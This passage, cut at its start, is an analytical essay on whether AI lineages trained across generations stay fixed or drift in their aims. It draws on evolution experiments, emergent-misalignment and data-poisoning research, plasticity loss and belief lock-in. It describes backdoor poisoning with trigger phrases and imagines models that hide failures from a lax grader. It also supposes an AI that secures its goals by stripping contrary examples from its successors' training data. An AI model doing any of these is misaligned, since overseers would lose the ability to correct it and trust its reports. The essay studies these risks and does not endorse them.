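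Geneticists call a one-way loss of this kind Muller's ratchet. But Gilestro notes that the simulation leaves out mutation, so it is weak evidence about lineages that can produce new variants. Networks that smooth their data sometimes produce them, and a lineage may also recover a lost variant from another lineage or a stored ancestor.

A lineage that rarely produces new variants hardly ever changes by chance, but it can still change quickly if something favours a new variant. Suppose a lineage expresses only A, trains on 10,000 outputs per generation, and produces C by mistake once in every 10,000 outputs. If nothing favours C, each new C has a one in 10,000 chance of eventually taking over, so drift replaces A about once in 10,000 generations. If C passes the filter one and a half times as often as A, each new C has about a 58% chance of spreading, and if it does spread, it reaches half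 of all outputs in a little over 20 generations.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes an experiment that began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, six from each of two strains that differed only in a neutral marker. The bacteria reproduced without exchanging genes, so new mutations supplied all the variation. Over 50,000 generations, fitness in a typical population rose by about 70%. A curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off.

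Some changes took far longer than others. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in its flask from the start. None of the others had done so after 66,000, although each had undergone billions of mutations. The ability required a rearrangement of DNA and worked well only in combination with other mutations. An AI lineage might likewise recover a simple disposition easily but take much longer to recover one that depends on several others.

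Lenski's bacteria have passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*. AI lineages will go through far fewer, so they can't rely on rare accidents as much. But they have sources of variation that bacteria lack. A new kind of task can draw out behaviour that no earlier batch contained, and developers or AI systems can deliberately redesign the training.

### How little data it takes to change a model

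Research on fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing else changes aims. In 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the effect largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course. The model seems to learn something about the kind of character that would write such code, as well as the code itself.

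The changes can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. Anyone who had surveyed the model's dispositions before the fine-tuning would have concluded that misalignment had disappeared. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty then lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

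A behaviour can be absent from a model's output while the means of producing it remain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that fine-tuning in four unrelated domains acted on the same pattern of internal activity, which existed before the fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model without any fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. In a lineage that restarts from the base model, every generation would start with such patterns. Nobody knows whether they would survive a long chain of continued training.

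*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the effect varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict where misalignment would appear. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the usual measure, a single rate calculated from answers to a small set of open questions. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but researchers have found the effect in several model families and sizes.

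The poisoning research mentioned earlier shows that a small number of examples can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

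This is better evidence about habits than about aims. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally, so the documents had added a rare behaviour without displacing the common ones. The change was also partly reversible. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the habit.

A shared source of data could nevertheless change a uniform population all at once. Suppose a flawed dataset would corrupt one model design in ten. If 100 lineages with independent designs trained on it, about ten would go wrong. If the 100 lineages were identical, there would be a 90% chance that none went wrong and a 10% chance that all of them did. A uniform population could therefore stay the same for many generations and then shift suddenly. Differences between lineages protect against this only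 if they make the lineages vulnerable to different flaws. Since emergent misalignment occurs across model families, using models from several developers might not provide enough protection.

### Loss of plasticity

Some evidence does favour rigidity. Networks that train for a very long time can become slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a cycle of eight languages, using 5 billion tokens of each before moving to the next, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its error fell.

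At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn it less efficiently. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The researchers estimated when it would begin with the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after roughly 9 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to a model more than 20 times larger than any they tested.

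Three small models that trained on a mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so variety in the training data did not prevent the loss. The largest became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. A lineage could therefore become rigid while its outputs remained varied.

The measured effect was small, though, and a model that learns more slowly can still learn. Restarted training would avoid the problem if the base model was still plastic. Developers using continued training could try limiting the size of the weights more strongly or periodically resetting inactive parts of the network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single internal change that explained the loss, so it isn't clear which remedy would work best. They measured how fast models learned a language,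 and dispositions might respond differently.

### Fixed aims in new circumstances

An aim that never changes can still produce new behaviour. Fisher's theorem covers only the effect of changes in the shares of variants. Frank writes the total change in average fitness as

Δw̄ = b · Δp + p′ · Δb

where p lists the shares of the variants, p′ lists their shares in the next generation, and b lists their effects on fitness. The first term is the part that Fisher attributed to selection. The second covers changes in context, such as a new test that treats the same output differently. In a uniform lineage the first term is zero, but the second need not be.

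The same distinction applies to conduct. Suppose every model in a lineage aims to please its grader. If developers replace a careless grader with one that checks every result, the models may start admitting failures they used to cover up, although their aim is the same. They could go back to covering up failures just as quickly if they gained control of the grading. A long record of stable, good behaviour would not rule this out, because the circumstances might not have changed during that time.

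### Why fewer cultures could mean more drift

In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a loss of diversity among human cultures makes their shared values drift more. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which often faced war, famine and disease. When one drifted into harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. Most have since merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single dominant culture of global elites. Cultures now rarely die out, while activists keep changing norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

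Hanson accepts that technology and business practices are still improving rapidly, because individuals and companies can easily try something different. He worries about norms that people have to share, which are hard for anyone to vary alone. In a 2024 talk outlined in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he compared this with biology, where he considers evolution between species more important than evolution within them.

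Hanson's argument and the rigidity argument both depend on the fact that selection requires differences. The rigidity argument is about variants within a lineage, which allow the lineage to change, while Hanson's is about differences between groups, which allow a successful group to replace one that has gone wrong.

| | Lineages differ from one another | Lineages are all alike |
|---|---|---|
| Much variety within each lineage | Each lineage can change, and better ones can replace worse ones | Aims can change everywhere together, with no rival to replace them |
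| Little variety within each lineage | Each lineage stays as it is, but the population can change as some lineages replace others | Aims stay as they are until new variants or an outside shock arrive |

Hanson's worry belongs in the upper right of the table, and rigidity in the lower right. A population could move between the two if new variants became more or less common.

Long-term drift also needs a steady supply of new variants. Without one, if a lineage's outputs follow a bell curve, their average typically drifts only about one initial standard deviation before variety runs out. If new variants keep the spread constant, the average never stops drifting. With 100 outputs per generation, its typical distance from the starting point is one standard deviation after 100 generations and ten after 10,000. The new variants that keep a lineage from becoming fixed can therefore also let it drift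 without limit.

Some of the drift Hanson describes is predictable. He suggests that people may be reverting to natural tendencies, such as laziness and selfishness, that older cultures suppressed. The counterpart in an AI lineage would be a return to its base model's biases once nothing selected against them.

The essay relies on broad historical trends and doesn't measure how fast norms drift, so it supports the mechanism better than any estimate of its strength. It also defines success as survival, and people wouldn't necessarily endorse a culture that spreads. Competition between AI lineages might favour those that attract the most users or computing power. Competition would then correct drift only in aims that affected this success, and could favour harmful aims that helped a lineage spread.

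### Growing confidence as a second route to rigidity

Beliefs can also become hard to change because those who hold them grow too certain, even while contrary evidence keeps arriving. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this could happen between people and an AI adviser. In its main mathematical example, the adviser and N − 1 people all estimate the same unknown number, and each makes a new, noisy observation in every round. The AI combines the people's stated beliefs with its own observations and announces the result. Each person then combines that announcement with their own observations.

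The problem is that people treat the announcement as independent evidence, although their own beliefs helped to shape it. They count their evidence twice and report the more confident belief back to the AI, which passes it on to everyone again. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. On a round trip, evidence goes from the AI to N − 1 people and back, so its weight in the AI's belief is multiplied by

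(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while genuine evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the earliest observations dominate permanently. At exactly 1, the group still approaches the truth but becomes overconfident.

With 101 agents, the threshold is reached when both weights are 0.1. If both are 0.2, each round trip multiplies the evidence by four, and after ten trips the AI counts the earliest evidence about a million times. New observations keep arriving, but even accurate ones have almost no effect. In this model, the belief becomes rigid because the AI counts old evidence repeatedly, not because variety is lost.

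The threshold is harder to pass than the example suggests, because it depends on how trust changes with group size. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the multiplier is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's belief more than an equally confident belief of their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups.

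A locked-in belief also need not be very wrong, because the theorem shows only that the group fails to reach the exact truth. In the example with weights of 0.2, if everyone observes equally well, the AI's final estimate is typically off by less than a tenth of the usual error in a single observation. An early bias that everyone shares is a greater danger, because the loop would preserve that too.

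Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents with opinions taken from online debates. The same model played an authority that read all the agents' opinions and announced a summary. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On each of the four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

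This is evidence that the agents converged, but it doesn't establish that their views became rigid, because the researchers did not test whether new evidence could later change the agents' minds. The same model played every agent, so the agents may have moved partly towards that model's own leanings.

The researchers also examined about a year of real conversations from 167,062 users in the WildChat logs. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. At each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in diversity turned downward, as we would expect from a feedback loop, though the results for one switch varied with the measure.

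When the researchers followed the most active users individually, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. The measures track which concepts people mention, and someone can mention fewer concepts without becoming more certain about any of them.

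### Confidence in a loop without people

The theorem covers any pattern of trust, so double-counting could also occur in a population of only AI systems. If each of N models gives the same weight λ to every other model's belief, each round multiplies the evidence by (N − 1)λ. A group of 101 models would pass the threshold at weights above 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the human example, because each model receives every other model's belief directly. Models with the same training data may also share errors from the start, which makes their agreement less informative.

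On the other hand, AI developers can record where training data come from more easily than people can trace the origins of their opinions. With records of which judgments descended from its own, a model could count them only once. Tests against reality could also correct false factual beliefs if the population gave new results enough weight.

The theory fits aims less well, because in the model fresh observations pull the group towards a true value, and no measurement can settle what aims an AI system should have. Keeping trust below the threshold would therefore only stop early judgments from gaining ever more weight through repetition. It would not guarantee that a population converged on good aims.

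One way to define confidence in an aim is as a disposition's log odds, which Roe and colleagues found can rise with each round of continued preference training. Suppose that each contrary example lowers the log odds by the same amount. Bringing a disposition down from 99.99% of outputs to 50% then takes only about twice as many examples as bringing it down from 99%, even though the alternatives start out a hundred times rarer. In this simple case, growing confidence makes a lineage harder to change, but developers could still reverse the disposition with a moderate amount of extra data. An AI system that deliberately preserved its goals, for instance by removing contrary examples from its successors' training data, could make those goals permanent without any loss of variety or growth in confidence.
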